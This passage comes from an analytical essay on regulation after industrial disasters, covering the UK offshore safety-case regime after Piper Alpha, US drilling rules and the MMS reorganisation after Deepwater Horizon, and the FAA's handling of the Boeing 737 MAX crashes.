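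2. It estimated how likely each accident was and how many people it could kill, partly through quantified risk assessment, which combines failure rates and consequences into numbers such as expected deaths per year.
3. It set out what it had done, or would do by a stated date, to reduce these risks to the lowest level that was "reasonably practicable".
4. It showed that people could survive a fire long enough to escape. This meant providing a temporary refuge, a protected space where the crew could shelter, along with a workable means of evacuation.
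5. It described its safety management system, including how it controlled contractors, and arranged for people outside the line of management to audit that system.
6. It consulted the workforce's safety representatives and sent the document to HSE.

"Reasonably practicable" is a legal test that weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. Suppose a platform has 20 years left to run, and a £2 million blast wall would cut the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 50 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. On average, the wall would save 0.8 lives over those 20 years, at £2.5 million per life. The operator must build the wall unless it can show that the cost is out of all proportion to the benefit.

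Most of the supporting rules were to be goal-based, setting a safety outcome and leaving the operator to show how it would achieve that outcome. For example, a goal-based rule would require protection from fire for as long as evacuation takes, and the operator might provide it with water, a wall or a different layout. A prescriptive rule might instead fix the flow of water from a sprinkler. Cullen expected some prescriptive rules would still be necessary.

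HSE's specialists then tested the case. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports that by the end of March 1995 the specialists had sent operators 13 notices of problems that had to be resolved before acceptance, and 575 of problems that might prevent it. In a sample of notices, almost 45% concerned engineering and another 40% concerned the analysis of hazards and risks. Some operators installed new equipment or better fire protection for escape routes as a result. From 30 November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case.

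Acceptance meant that HSE found the operator's demonstration adequate, but the operator remained responsible for the platform's safety. The need for acceptance shifted the burden of proof to the operator, who now had to stop operating if it could not make a convincing case, even if it had broken no specific rule.

Once HSE had accepted a safety case, much of the practical burden moved back to its inspectors. They had to find out whether the platform still matched the case, which could remain persuasive long after the valves it described had begun to stick.

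### A solution that already existed

Britain already had similar rules for hazardous sites on land. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 workers, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin, a toxic chemical. These and other accidents led to a European directive on major industrial hazards in 1982, which Britain put into effect through its CIMAH regulations of 1984. The regulations did not apply offshore, but they required operators of the most hazardous sites on land to send HSE a report on their major hazards and how they controlled them.

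Cullen's emphasis on auditing an operator's management is close to the approach Norway already used offshore. In March 1980 the Alexander Kielland, a floating rig that housed oil workers, capsized, killing 123 people. Norway's petroleum regulator had already begun asking companies to check their own compliance, and in the years after the accident it made this "internal control" the basis of its offshore regime. Each company had to run a system for finding and correcting its own failures, and the regulator audited that system instead of trying to inspect every component. From 1981 the regulator also asked companies to assess the major risks of a new platform during its design.

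The industry supported much of the change. Its trade association, UKOOA, asked the inquiry for one regulator in place of four and for audits of operators' management. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that operators expected to have spent £750 million on safety measures between the fire and the end of 1990. However, UKOOA made its proposals when the deaths were already in the news and a judge was about to make recommendations, so its support is stronger evidence that the fire changed the industry's position than that reform was coming anyway.

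Safety cases would probably have reached the North Sea at some point without the fire, because British safety law had been moving from detailed prescriptions towards goals since the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. But ministers had gone four years without extending the onshore model offshore, and Morrison was still defending the existing regime in December 1988. The fire almost certainly brought the change forward, and it also made the requirements stricter. As Barrell explains, an onshore operator only had to provide information, while an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and win the regulator's acceptance. It is also hard to imagine the government funding hundreds of new staff without the 167 deaths.

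The requirement for a temporary refuge was shaped by this particular fire, much as Three Mile Island shaped the order for a valve-position indicator. As a result, it suited other kinds of installation poorly. HSE conceded that Cullen's analysis had mainly concerned large fixed platforms, and said it would let small and mobile installations make different arrangements. Drilling companies still complained in 1995 that the Regulations were designed for a kind of accident their rigs were unlikely to have.

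### Whether platforms became safer

For the 1995 evaluation, HSE took thirteen installations whose safety cases estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths across the thirteen fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. These figures need some care, because they were calculated by operators who wanted HSE's acceptance and they counted work that was still to be done. HSE thought it unlikely that the Regulations alone explained the reduction.

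Researchers from Aberdeen University, working for HSE, estimated that the Regulations had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, about half of what it had spent in response to the fire and the inquiry. They also asked 21 companies what had shaped their safety management systems. Nine credited the Regulations, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence, so even a perfect measure of improvement would not show how much was due to the Regulations.

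Leaks of oil and gas are a more direct measure, because fires like Piper Alpha's begin with a leak. HSE classes leaks as minor, significant or major. An MP quoted in Hansard's *North Sea Oil and Gas Industry* (2009) said that significant leaks had fallen since the mid-1990s but levelled off at 60 to 70 a year between 2005 and 2008, and that the leak that destroyed Piper Alpha would be classed as significant. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) records 39 significant leaks and 8 major ones in 2012. Unvalidated figures in OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) add up to 19 significant leaks and no major ones in 2025. In February 2026 there was a major leak of hydraulic oil on Piper B, Piper Alpha's successor.

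Part of the decline reflects a shrinking industry. HSE's rate of leaks of all sizes, relative to production, was the same in 2021 as in 2012, but 28 of the 91 leaks counted in 2021 were reportable only under later European rules. Without them, the rate would have fallen by about 30%. The decline in serious leaks looks real, but most of the recorded improvement since 2008 came at least fifteen years after the Regulations took effect, so other causes must have contributed.

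Deaths on installations have become rare. HSE counted four from 2012 to 2021, and none in the last five of those years. These figures leave out helicopter flights to and from the platforms, which another regulator oversees. The same MP cited 125 deaths in British offshore helicopter accidents between 1976 and 2009. The number of falls and crushed limbs is also a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. No British platform has had a fire on the scale of Piper Alpha's since 1988, but that fire was the only one of its size in more than twenty years up to then, so luck may explain the record here too.

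### Neglected maintenance

Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total, under Key Programme 3 (KP3) to see how well operators maintained the equipment that prevents or limits a major accident. According to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009), the plant was in poor physical condition at more than half of the installations, and backlogs of non-routine maintenance reached 26,000 hours. The news site Energy Voice reported that only half of the deluge equipment, which sprays water on a fire, passed its test.

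Powell (2008), in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, traces the decline to the 1990s, when low oil prices led companies to cut their offshore workforce and then their maintenance. Powell, who headed HSE's Offshore Division, concluded that senior managers had given maintenance too low a priority and often watched injury statistics more closely than the warning signs of a major accident. Even on mobile drilling rigs, which did better than production platforms overall, inspectors worried about the doors and ventilation of the temporary refuges and about the deluge systems, all of which had been issues at Piper Alpha.

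Every one of these installations needed an accepted safety case to operate. The law had not loosened, but the protection it was supposed to guarantee had still weakened, because the companies' maintenance budgets rose and fell with the price of oil. A study of the legislation alone would have missed this decline and found only that regulation had tightened and stayed tight.

The same episode also counts somewhat in the regime's favour, because the regulator found the problem before a disaster happened. HSE's review of the industry's response, published in 2009, found good progress, with work under way on all the most serious issues. But it took renewed attention to prompt the review. HSE's *Key programme final reports* records that a minister ordered it during a parliamentary debate to mark the twentieth anniversary of the fire.

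### The complaint about paperwork

Managers told the Aberdeen researchers that preparing and submitting safety cases was too bureaucratic. One manager had to write separate cases for rigs of identical design. Sceptics in the industry complained of large amounts of paperwork that brought no real improvement. Almost a quarter of the 1,102 workers who answered a survey mistakenly thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and Powell later found that workers did not understand how it related to the equipment they maintained.

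People may also write a safety case to prove a conclusion they already hold. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the hazards that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

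Charles Woolfson, an academic critic of the industry, also criticised the regime in Times Higher Education, arguing that companies had exploited the language of goal-setting to resist any rule with a specific target, which left them wide discretion over how to comply. Woolfson also wrote that, within a few years of the disaster, the energy minister was urging operators to suggest more rules to remove.

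HSE answered the paperwork complaint by arguing that much of the benefit came before anyone read the document. Operators who knew that specialists would probe their case had a reason to find and fix problems first, and one manager told the researchers that the Regulations had forced the company "to go back to first principles". The industry's association, by then called Oil & Gas UK, still held in OGUK (2012) that the Regulations had transformed how operators managed major hazards. HSE's argument is persuasive for the early 1990s, when companies were examining old platforms systematically for the first time and finding things to repair. It is less persuasive for the fourth revision of an accepted case, when copying the previous text is easier than rethinking it. Thirty years after the fire, Thompson and Taylor (2018) asked in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* how to make the documents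 more relevant.

### The regime since 2005

New regulations in 2005 reduced the burden on operators, who no longer had to resubmit each safety case every three years but had to review it thoroughly at least every five. Further regulations in 2015 implemented a European directive adopted after the Deepwater Horizon blowout and extended the regime to environmental damage. HSE now acts jointly with the environmental regulator in the government's energy department. The department is therefore involved again in overseeing major accidents, though HSE kept responsibility for workers' safety. An installation still cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* counts more than 340 offshore installations and onshore pipeline networks under accepted cases.

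The compliance record is less encouraging. In 2018, HSE warned the industry about stagnating safety performance (HSE, *Process safety leadership of offshore operators*, 2025). In 2024, inspectors gave a rating of poor or worse in 30% of their assessments and found 616 breaches at 102 installations, most often in maintenance (Moore, *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*, 2025). HSE issued 23 enforcement notices that year and prosecuted nobody. The share of poor ratings was 34% in 2020 and 26% in 2021, so there is no clear trend. HSE inspects weaker operators more often, which makes the industry look worse than it is.

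One persistent fault is the failure to isolate equipment properly, the kind of fault that started the fire on Piper Alpha. To work safely on a pump, a crew must cut it off from everything under pressure and keep it cut off until the work is finished. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) lists isolation failures among the main causes of oil and gas leaks on British installations. The HSE inspector Scott Templeton says that most operators have adequate written procedures and that the problem is people not following them. But HSE inspectors also found plant drawings that did not match the plant, and electronic systems that encouraged staff to copy old risk assessments into new jobs.

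## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: new drilling rules without a new safety statute

The United States did not adopt safety cases after Piper Alpha and still relied mainly on prescriptive rules in 2010. On 20 April that year, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 workers. The crew had been preparing to seal the well and leave it for later production. The cement at the bottom did not hold, and the crew and BP's managers misread a pressure test that should have warned them. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to shut off the well in an emergency, also failed.

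Oil flowed for 87 days. A new cap stopped the flow on 15 July, and a relief well permanently sealed the well on 19 September (Aldy 2011, *Real-Time Economic Analysis*). The government estimated that about 4.9 million barrels escaped, nearly twenty times as much as from the Exxon Valdez.

President Barack Obama appointed a National Commission to investigate, and it reported in January 2011. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) quotes the commission's conclusion that "failure of industry management" was the "clear root cause". The commission also faulted government oversight. It recommended an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, risk-based regulation modelled partly on Britain's safety cases, an industry self-policing body like the nuclear industry's INPO, and a higher limit on what companies must pay for spills.

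### The regulator before the spill

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency with about 1,600 staff, leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In 2008 the department's inspector general had already reported that staff in a unit that took royalties in the form of oil and gas had accepted gifts from the industry, and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Another report, on rig inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, came out a month after the explosion. Time's *The Minerals Management Service* quoted a manager's explanation of why inspectors accepted gifts from oil companies ("They skeet shoot together") and concluded that the industry had captured the agency.

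Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it regulates at the public's expense. In *Captured by Disaster* (2014), Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation at George Washington University, examines how far capture explains the MMS's failure. He grants that the agency looks at first like perhaps the clearest recent case. One popular theory was that collecting revenue gave the agency a reason to go easy on drillers, since revenue depends on production. Carrigan compared this theory with how the agency worked.

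The revenue staff were mostly accountants and auditors in Colorado, and the safety staff were mostly engineers and scientists near the Gulf. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports Carrigan's point that the worst misconduct occurred on the revenue side. The two sides had trouble even sharing production data, so if either mission obstructed the other, regulation probably obstructed revenue collection. Congress's auditor, GAO, focused on revenue collection, writing 34 reports on it between 1986 and 2009, compared with seven on the agency's offshore management and eight on both.

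Carrigan puts more weight on what politicians and the public wanted. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* counts 22 congressional hearings from 1982 to 1995 at which MMS staff testified and offshore regulation was a substantial topic. From 1996 to 2009, regulation came up in only one hearing with MMS testimony, and that hearing mostly concerned drilling on land. A 1995 law waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, and every later law on the subject before the spill mainly promoted exploration or revenue. In Gallup's polls, the public favoured environmental protection over economic growth by nearly four to one in 1990, but favoured growth by 15 percentage points in early 2010. The safety record was also reassuring. Operations in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, and less than three weeks before the explosion Obama said that modern rigs "generally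 don't cause spills".

This is good evidence against blaming the revenue office, but weaker evidence about the conflict between leasing and safety, because the MMS had deliberately put those two functions in one closely integrated division. The inspectors at Lake Charles also worked on the safety side. Political demand for oil doesn't rule out industry influence either, since oil companies lobby Congress as well as regulators. Carrigan's own wider research found that American agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average, though this may be partly because several tasks are hard to coordinate.

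### What the administration could do alone

A 1953 statute, heavily revised in 1978, already let the Interior Department regulate offshore drilling, so the department could tighten its rules without a new law, as the nuclear regulator could after Three Mile Island. The entries up to 2013 in the following table come from Carrigan.

| Date | Measure | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Moratorium | Six-month halt to new wells in more than 500 feet of water |
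| May 2010 | Secretary's Order 3299 | Division of the MMS into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue |
| June 2010 | Two notices to operators | Chief executives certify their operations; plans describe the worst possible blowout and the response to it |
| October 2010 | Drilling Safety Rule | More tests of blowout preventers; engineers and independent experts check well designs and control equipment |
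| October 2010 | Workplace Safety Rule | Every operator runs a safety and environmental management system (SEMS) by November 2011 |
| April 2013 | SEMS II | Any worker may stop dangerous work; accredited outsiders audit the system |
| April 2016 | Well control rule | Stricter requirements for blowout preventers, well design, cementing and monitoring |

The courts slowed some of these changes. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the first moratorium as too broad, so the department issued a narrower one with much the same effect. In October, the same court struck down the safety notice because the MMS had skipped the public notice and comment that American law requires for new rules. By then, the department's emergency Drilling Safety Rule contained many of the same requirements.

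The department lifted the moratorium in October 2010 but approved no new deep-water well until the end of February 2011. The first permit went to Noble Energy, which could show it had access to an industry consortium's equipment for capping a runaway well. This shifted the burden of proof, because before the spill the government had let companies drill in a mile of water although nobody had equipment ready to stop a blowout there.

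SEMS came closest to what the National Commission admired in the North Sea. It requires an operator to identify hazards, write procedures for controlling them, train workers and manage changes to equipment. But work can start without the regulator accepting the system, whereas Britain's regulator must first accept a safety case. The content came from a voluntary standard of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. The MMS had worked with API on such systems since the early 1990s and had taken the first steps towards a rule in 2006. Carrigan writes that only the spill provided the impetus to make SEMS mandatory, so this measure fits Kingdon's account, in which a solution is prepared before a problem creates the chance to adopt it.

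The industry's new self-policing body, the Center for Offshore Safety, opened in October 2011. Its founders named the nuclear industry's equivalent, INPO, as a model but placed the centre inside API, which lobbies for oil companies, although the National Commission had warned against this. An offshore company also has less to fear from a competitor's accident than a nuclear utility does, though the moratorium had shown that one company's blowout could stop other companies' drilling for months.

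### Why Congress did not pass a safety law

On 30 July 2010 the House of Representatives passed the CLEAR Act, which would have written the division of the MMS into law. It would also have abolished the Oil Pollution Act of 1990's $75 million limit on an offshore operator's liability for damages. The Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, introduced a similar bill but never brought it to a vote.

The old limit applied to economic and environmental damage, but not to clean-up costs or cases of gross negligence. BP waived it and eventually paid more than $60 billion. The limit still matters for the next spill, particularly if the company responsible is smaller than BP. The Interior Department raised it to about $134 million in 2014 to account for inflation, but only Congress could replace it. In 2012 Congress passed a law that sent most of the pollution fines to the Gulf states for restoration,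 but the law did not regulate drilling.

Attention had started to fall before the House voted. Carrigan counted articles on offshore oil and gas in the New York Times and Washington Post and found 20 in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. Coverage was much lower in June, while oil was still flowing, and by August it was approaching its usual level. Public opinion moved back too. A month into the spill, Gallup found that people who prioritized the environment outnumbered those who prioritized energy production by 16 percentage points. The following March, energy production led by nine points, its largest lead in the poll up to then.

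There was also no finished safety bill for a policy entrepreneur to promote. When the rig exploded, the bills before Congress to reorganise the MMS were mostly meant to improve revenue collection, and none proposed splitting the agency. The CLEAR Act, introduced in 2009, would originally have merged the MMS with the office that managed oil on federal land, and its sponsors had to reverse that plan after the spill. By contrast, Congress had argued over oil-spill bills for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez spill.

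Politics was an even greater obstacle. A contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and senators from oil states objected that unlimited liability would drive smaller companies out of the Gulf because they could not insure against it. The objection was serious, though a higher limit or a shared industry fund might have met it. Republicans then won the House in November. By the time the National Commission published its recommendations two months later, the chance to pass a law had mostly gone. Lord Cullen's inquiry took more than twice as long, but British ministers had promised in advance to carry out its safety recommendations and had the parliamentary majority to do so.

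Carrigan suggests that dividing the MMS relieved some of the pressure for action without changing much, and that this may have been useful. On this view, a symbolic reform can stop a government from locking in rules that the public will no longer want once its alarm has passed. The argument treats the calmer opinion of 2011 as the public's true preference. But Gallup had asked people to choose between energy and the environment, and someone who wants more drilling may also want blowout preventers that work. People may also have stopped worrying because the oil was no longer on television, rather than because the risk had fallen.

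### A law in Europe

The European Union did pass a law, a 2013 directive on the safety of offshore oil and gas operations, which cites Deepwater Horizon among its reasons although the spill had harmed no European coast. The authorities must accept an operator's report on major hazards before production begins, and independent experts must verify the equipment that matters most for safety. Governments must keep safety decisions separate from decisions about licensing and revenue, and must check that a company could pay for an accident before giving it a licence. The directive also extended liability for environmental damage from coastal waters to the whole of a member state's offshore zone. Governments had until July 2015 to put it into national law.

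Much of this came from the North Sea, so the EU already had a tested solution, which also made agreement easier. Britain, then still a member and one of the largest producers, already required safety cases. The change was greater for countries with little drilling and less developed rules. The European Commission first proposed a regulation, which would have applied directly in every member country, but Britain and the industry resisted and got a directive, which lets each country write its own law. Deepwater Horizon therefore probably did more in Europe to spread existing rules than to tighten the strictest ones.

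### The well control rule under three presidents

The most detailed American rule came six years after the spill. According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, the rule, dated 29 April 2016, combined scattered requirements, adopted ten newer industry standards and acted on recommendations from several investigations of the spill. Blowout preventers in deep water needed two sets of blades that could cut through the drill pipe, so that one could still cut it if the other failed. Operators had to take the preventers apart for a full inspection at least every five years and monitor difficult wells from shore in real time.

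One day short of a year later, President Donald Trump ordered the department to reconsider the rule. Industry groups asked it to remove every requirement that went beyond API's own standard for blowout preventers, according to *Rollback*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The regulator was also granting waivers. Harvard's timeline mentions reports of 1,700 before the revised rule came out in May 2019.

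The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) said that the revised well control rule removed unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. The revision relaxed the requirements for real-time monitoring and dropped a plan for the government to approve the organisations that certify equipment. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the regulator had ignored the evidence behind the original rule. In 2022, under President Joe Biden, the department said that the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions". In August 2023 it restored some of them, including a firmer requirement that a blowout preventer be able to close and seal the well.

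After Trump returned to office in 2025, the Interior Secretary put the 2023 version on a list of rules to suspend, revise or rescind. BSEE (2025), the regulatory agenda of the safety bureau that succeeded the MMS, scheduled a revision. The resulting proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 23 February, is surprisingly small. Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. They would no longer have to send failure reports to the bureau if it had named another organisation to collect them. They would keep their independent inspectors' qualifications on file and submit them only on request. The bureau estimated that the whole industry would save $434,412 over ten years, less than the cost of running a deep-water rig for a day. Comments closed in March, and no final version seems to have followed by early December.

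The proposal keeps the stronger sealing requirement, and according to the history in the same document, even the 2019 revision left most of the 2016 rule unchanged. Operators had already bought much of the equipment by then, and the rule relied heavily on standards the industry had written for itself. BP's losses had also given every company a reason to want a working blowout preventer. SEMS may even expand, since the 2025 agenda proposed adding cybersecurity and adopting a newer edition of API's standard with additional risk-management measures.

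Rules for the Arctic look less secure. In August 2026 the department proposed relaxing its 2016 requirements for exploratory drilling off Alaska. *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the department defended the proposal as a cut in unnecessary regulation. *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026) notes that this was the second such attempt under Trump. Few companies have already paid to comply with the Arctic rules, because few drill there.

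### Dividing the regulator and reuniting it

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the MMS because its three missions conflicted (Interior Department, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*). The revenue office became independent in October 2010. A year later the remainder split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handled safety.

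The new safety bureau had its own director and budget, but daily work changed little. A 2012 GAO report, which Carrigan cites, found that the two bureaus shared a computer system and an office in New Orleans, where staff could "walk down the hall" to settle a question. A task force had identified 49 points where the bureaus depended on each other. Extra money may have mattered more than the new structure. In September 2010 the Obama administration asked Congress for another $91 million for offshore oversight and the reorganisation, including $25 million from higher inspection fees.

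In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would reunite the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration to raise efficiency and speed up permits (Newsday, 2026). *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that senior Democrats wanted an investigation because the merger could weaken oversight. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July, two days after that report.

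The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate and leaves every existing safety rule in force. It argues that separate leadership and support staff duplicated work, and that reviews of the disaster blamed companies' operational failures, not the structure of the MMS. The second argument is a selective reading of the National Commission, which blamed the companies most but also wanted safety officials to have more independence than Salazar had given them. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, overstates the commission's role. It says that the bureaus were created on the commission's recommendation, but Salazar had ordered the split before the commission began work.

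*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the old regulator have warned that the merger could cause problems for safety and environmental oversight. Their concern is reasonable, even though splitting the old regulator changed little in daily work. A head of safety who reports to the same director as the leasing staff can lose an argument about a delay without anyone outside the agency hearing about it. How much this matters will depend on who reports to whom in the new agency and who has the final say, which its director has nine months to settle.

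The merger did not need Congress because the Senate never passed the CLEAR Act. Salazar had divided the regulator by order, and sixteen years later Secretary Burgum reunited most of it the same way. The drilling rules have lasted better, partly because changing one requires a published proposal, public comment and reasons that can survive a lawsuit. The 2010 safety notice, which these rules replaced, failed because it had not gone through that procedure.

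### Spill plans and the accident record

The 87-day spill did not lead to new regulations for the oil spill response plans that operators must have. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a report dated November 2026, found that the regulations still date from 1997. BSEE started work on an update soon after its creation in 2011 and issued guidance, but in May 2026 the proposed rule was stalled within the Interior Department. BSEE had also carried out fewer exercises and equipment checks each year since 2019, and it met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years. Officials blamed a smaller staff and changed priorities, but also said they had fewer plans to oversee.

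It is much harder to say whether drilling became safer because, as with the reactor rules after Three Mile Island, there is no unaffected group for comparison, and the amount of drilling changed with the price of oil. Compliance with SEMS had gaps from the start. In November 2012, a year after the deadline, an explosion killed three workers on a Gulf platform run by Black Elk Energy. Contractors had been welding on pipes that still contained flammable vapour, a hazard that an effective management system should have caught.

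The volume of oil spilled is a poor measure of the new rules' effect, because a single blowout can release more oil than decades of small leaks. Macondo released about 40 times as much as all operations in federal waters had spilled in the previous 35 years. The absence of another such blowout since 2010 is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules work. The previous notorious one in American federal waters was off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969, 41 years before Macondo. If such disasters happened at random about once every 41 years, the chance of going 16 years without one would be roughly two in three, even if the rules had not changed.

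## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019: limits on self-certification

Congress passed an aircraft-safety law after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, though it had passed no drilling-safety law after Deepwater Horizon. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on its way from Addis Ababa to Nairobi on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, false data from a single sensor triggered the same software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let the MAX keep flying after the first crash and grounded it three days after the second.

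### Why Boeing checked its own aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new model, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own staff. Under the present system, which the FAA set up in 2005 on instructions from Congress, a unit inside Boeing does much of the detailed work of checking whether an aircraft meets the rules. Boeing pays the unit's members, who numbered about 1,000 in 2015, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019).

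Supporters of delegation argued that the FAA had too few staff and approved new aircraft too slowly. In 2015 Ray Conner, then the head of Boeing's airliner business, complained to Congress about the time officials spent on seats, lavatories and galleys. He said that if the FAA left these to Boeing, it could concentrate on new technology. The software behind the crashes was the kind of new technology he meant. A congressman also argued that Boeing had a "vested interest" in safety, since unsafe aircraft would not sell for long. That incentive is real, but a company that is late with an aircraft may still worry more about this year's delay than about the remote risk of an accident.

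On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, President Donald Trump signed a law that extended the FAA's delegation of certification work to companies. The law, recorded in the notes to the US Code, required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual. The FAA could restrict a function only after handing it over, and only if an inspection or investigation then showed that safety required the restriction. The regulator therefore had the burden of proving that a company should not check its own work. Boeing had campaigned for more delegation for years, and it reported spending $15 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in 2018.

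This law shows which way Congress was moving just before the crashes. It did not cause them, because the FAA had already certified the first MAX in March 2017.

### The software at fault

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which indicates how close an aircraft is to stalling. The MAX had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS read only one. If that sensor wrongly reported a dangerously high angle, the software forced the nose down in normal flight. When the pilots brought it back up, MCAS could push it down again.

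Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, the MAX's flight-control software. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had removed MCAS from the flight manual. Boeing also relied on those pilots to respond if the software failed, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation. FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would recognise and react to this type of failure within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test result.

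After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed how the FAA had certified MCAS, and neither found a breach of the rules. These findings were too lenient, since the Justice Department later charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about the software. In its review, Boeing listed several analyses that its engineers had skipped or had not updated after changing the design, but concluded that the rules had not required them. If Boeing was right about that, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have been enough.

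### A projection of 15 more crashes

The FAA first responded with an emergency directive, which FlightGlobal dates to 7 November 2018. The directive, which did not mention MCAS, warned that a faulty sensor could cause the nose to pitch down and required airlines to make sure pilots knew how to recover.

On 3 December the agency completed a risk analysis, using a standard method for estimating how many accidents a known defect will cause across a fleet. The agency assumed that 4,800 MAX aircraft would eventually be in service, over a fleet lifetime of about 30 years, and that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly. According to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), crews had to react within ten seconds. On these assumptions, the agency estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over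 2,900 deaths.

But the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and its own figures implied a much smaller risk until then. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If an average of about 400 aircraft were flying between December and July, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 3%. This estimate is rough, and it might double if the 30 years included the time Boeing needed to build the fleet. But it helps explain why officials left the aircraft in service despite a forecast of 15 crashes.

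The assumption about pilots had very little evidence behind it. Airlines had received about 240 MAX aircraft by the time of the Lion Air crash, most of them within the previous year, so the whole fleet had flown for 170 aircraft-years at most. One crash in that time is more than fifty times the projected rate. The projection could be right only if the first crash was extraordinarily bad luck or a reminder to pilots had removed about 98% of the danger.

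The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. By December, crews had faced the fault twice and lost one aircraft. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they do not support a figure of one in 100. If ten crews in 100 failed and nothing else in the analysis changed, the projection would rise to about 150 crashes.

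### Why one crash was not enough

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, defended the decision at a congressional hearing that December. According to Aerospace America, he said the agency had thought the emergency directive was sufficient. He also said the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash at the time, but he later told the committee in writing that the agency had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". Boeing said its own risk analysis had agreed with the FAA's.

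Lion Air had a poor safety record, so its pilots or mechanics might have been to blame for the crash. If they were, changes to the aircraft's design would be less urgent. In February 2019, FAA officials described the crash to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as a "one-off".

The fix also seemed close. Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots in November that new software might take about six weeks. *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*, from the Project On Government Oversight, notes that Boeing submitted its proposal to the FAA on 21 January. The promise of a solution was enough to end the opportunity for policy change. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the old software.

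The projection was also secret until the committee released it in December 2019, whereas the public learned of the crash at once. The committee never established which of the FAA's leaders had seen the projection, and Bahrami said he was unfamiliar with the details. If the families of the Lion Air victims, the pilots' unions or foreign regulators had read in December 2018 that the FAA expected a fatal crash every two years without a fix, the agency would have found it much harder to wait.

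After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA ran a new risk analysis that day and grounded the aircraft on 13 March, later than most other regulators.

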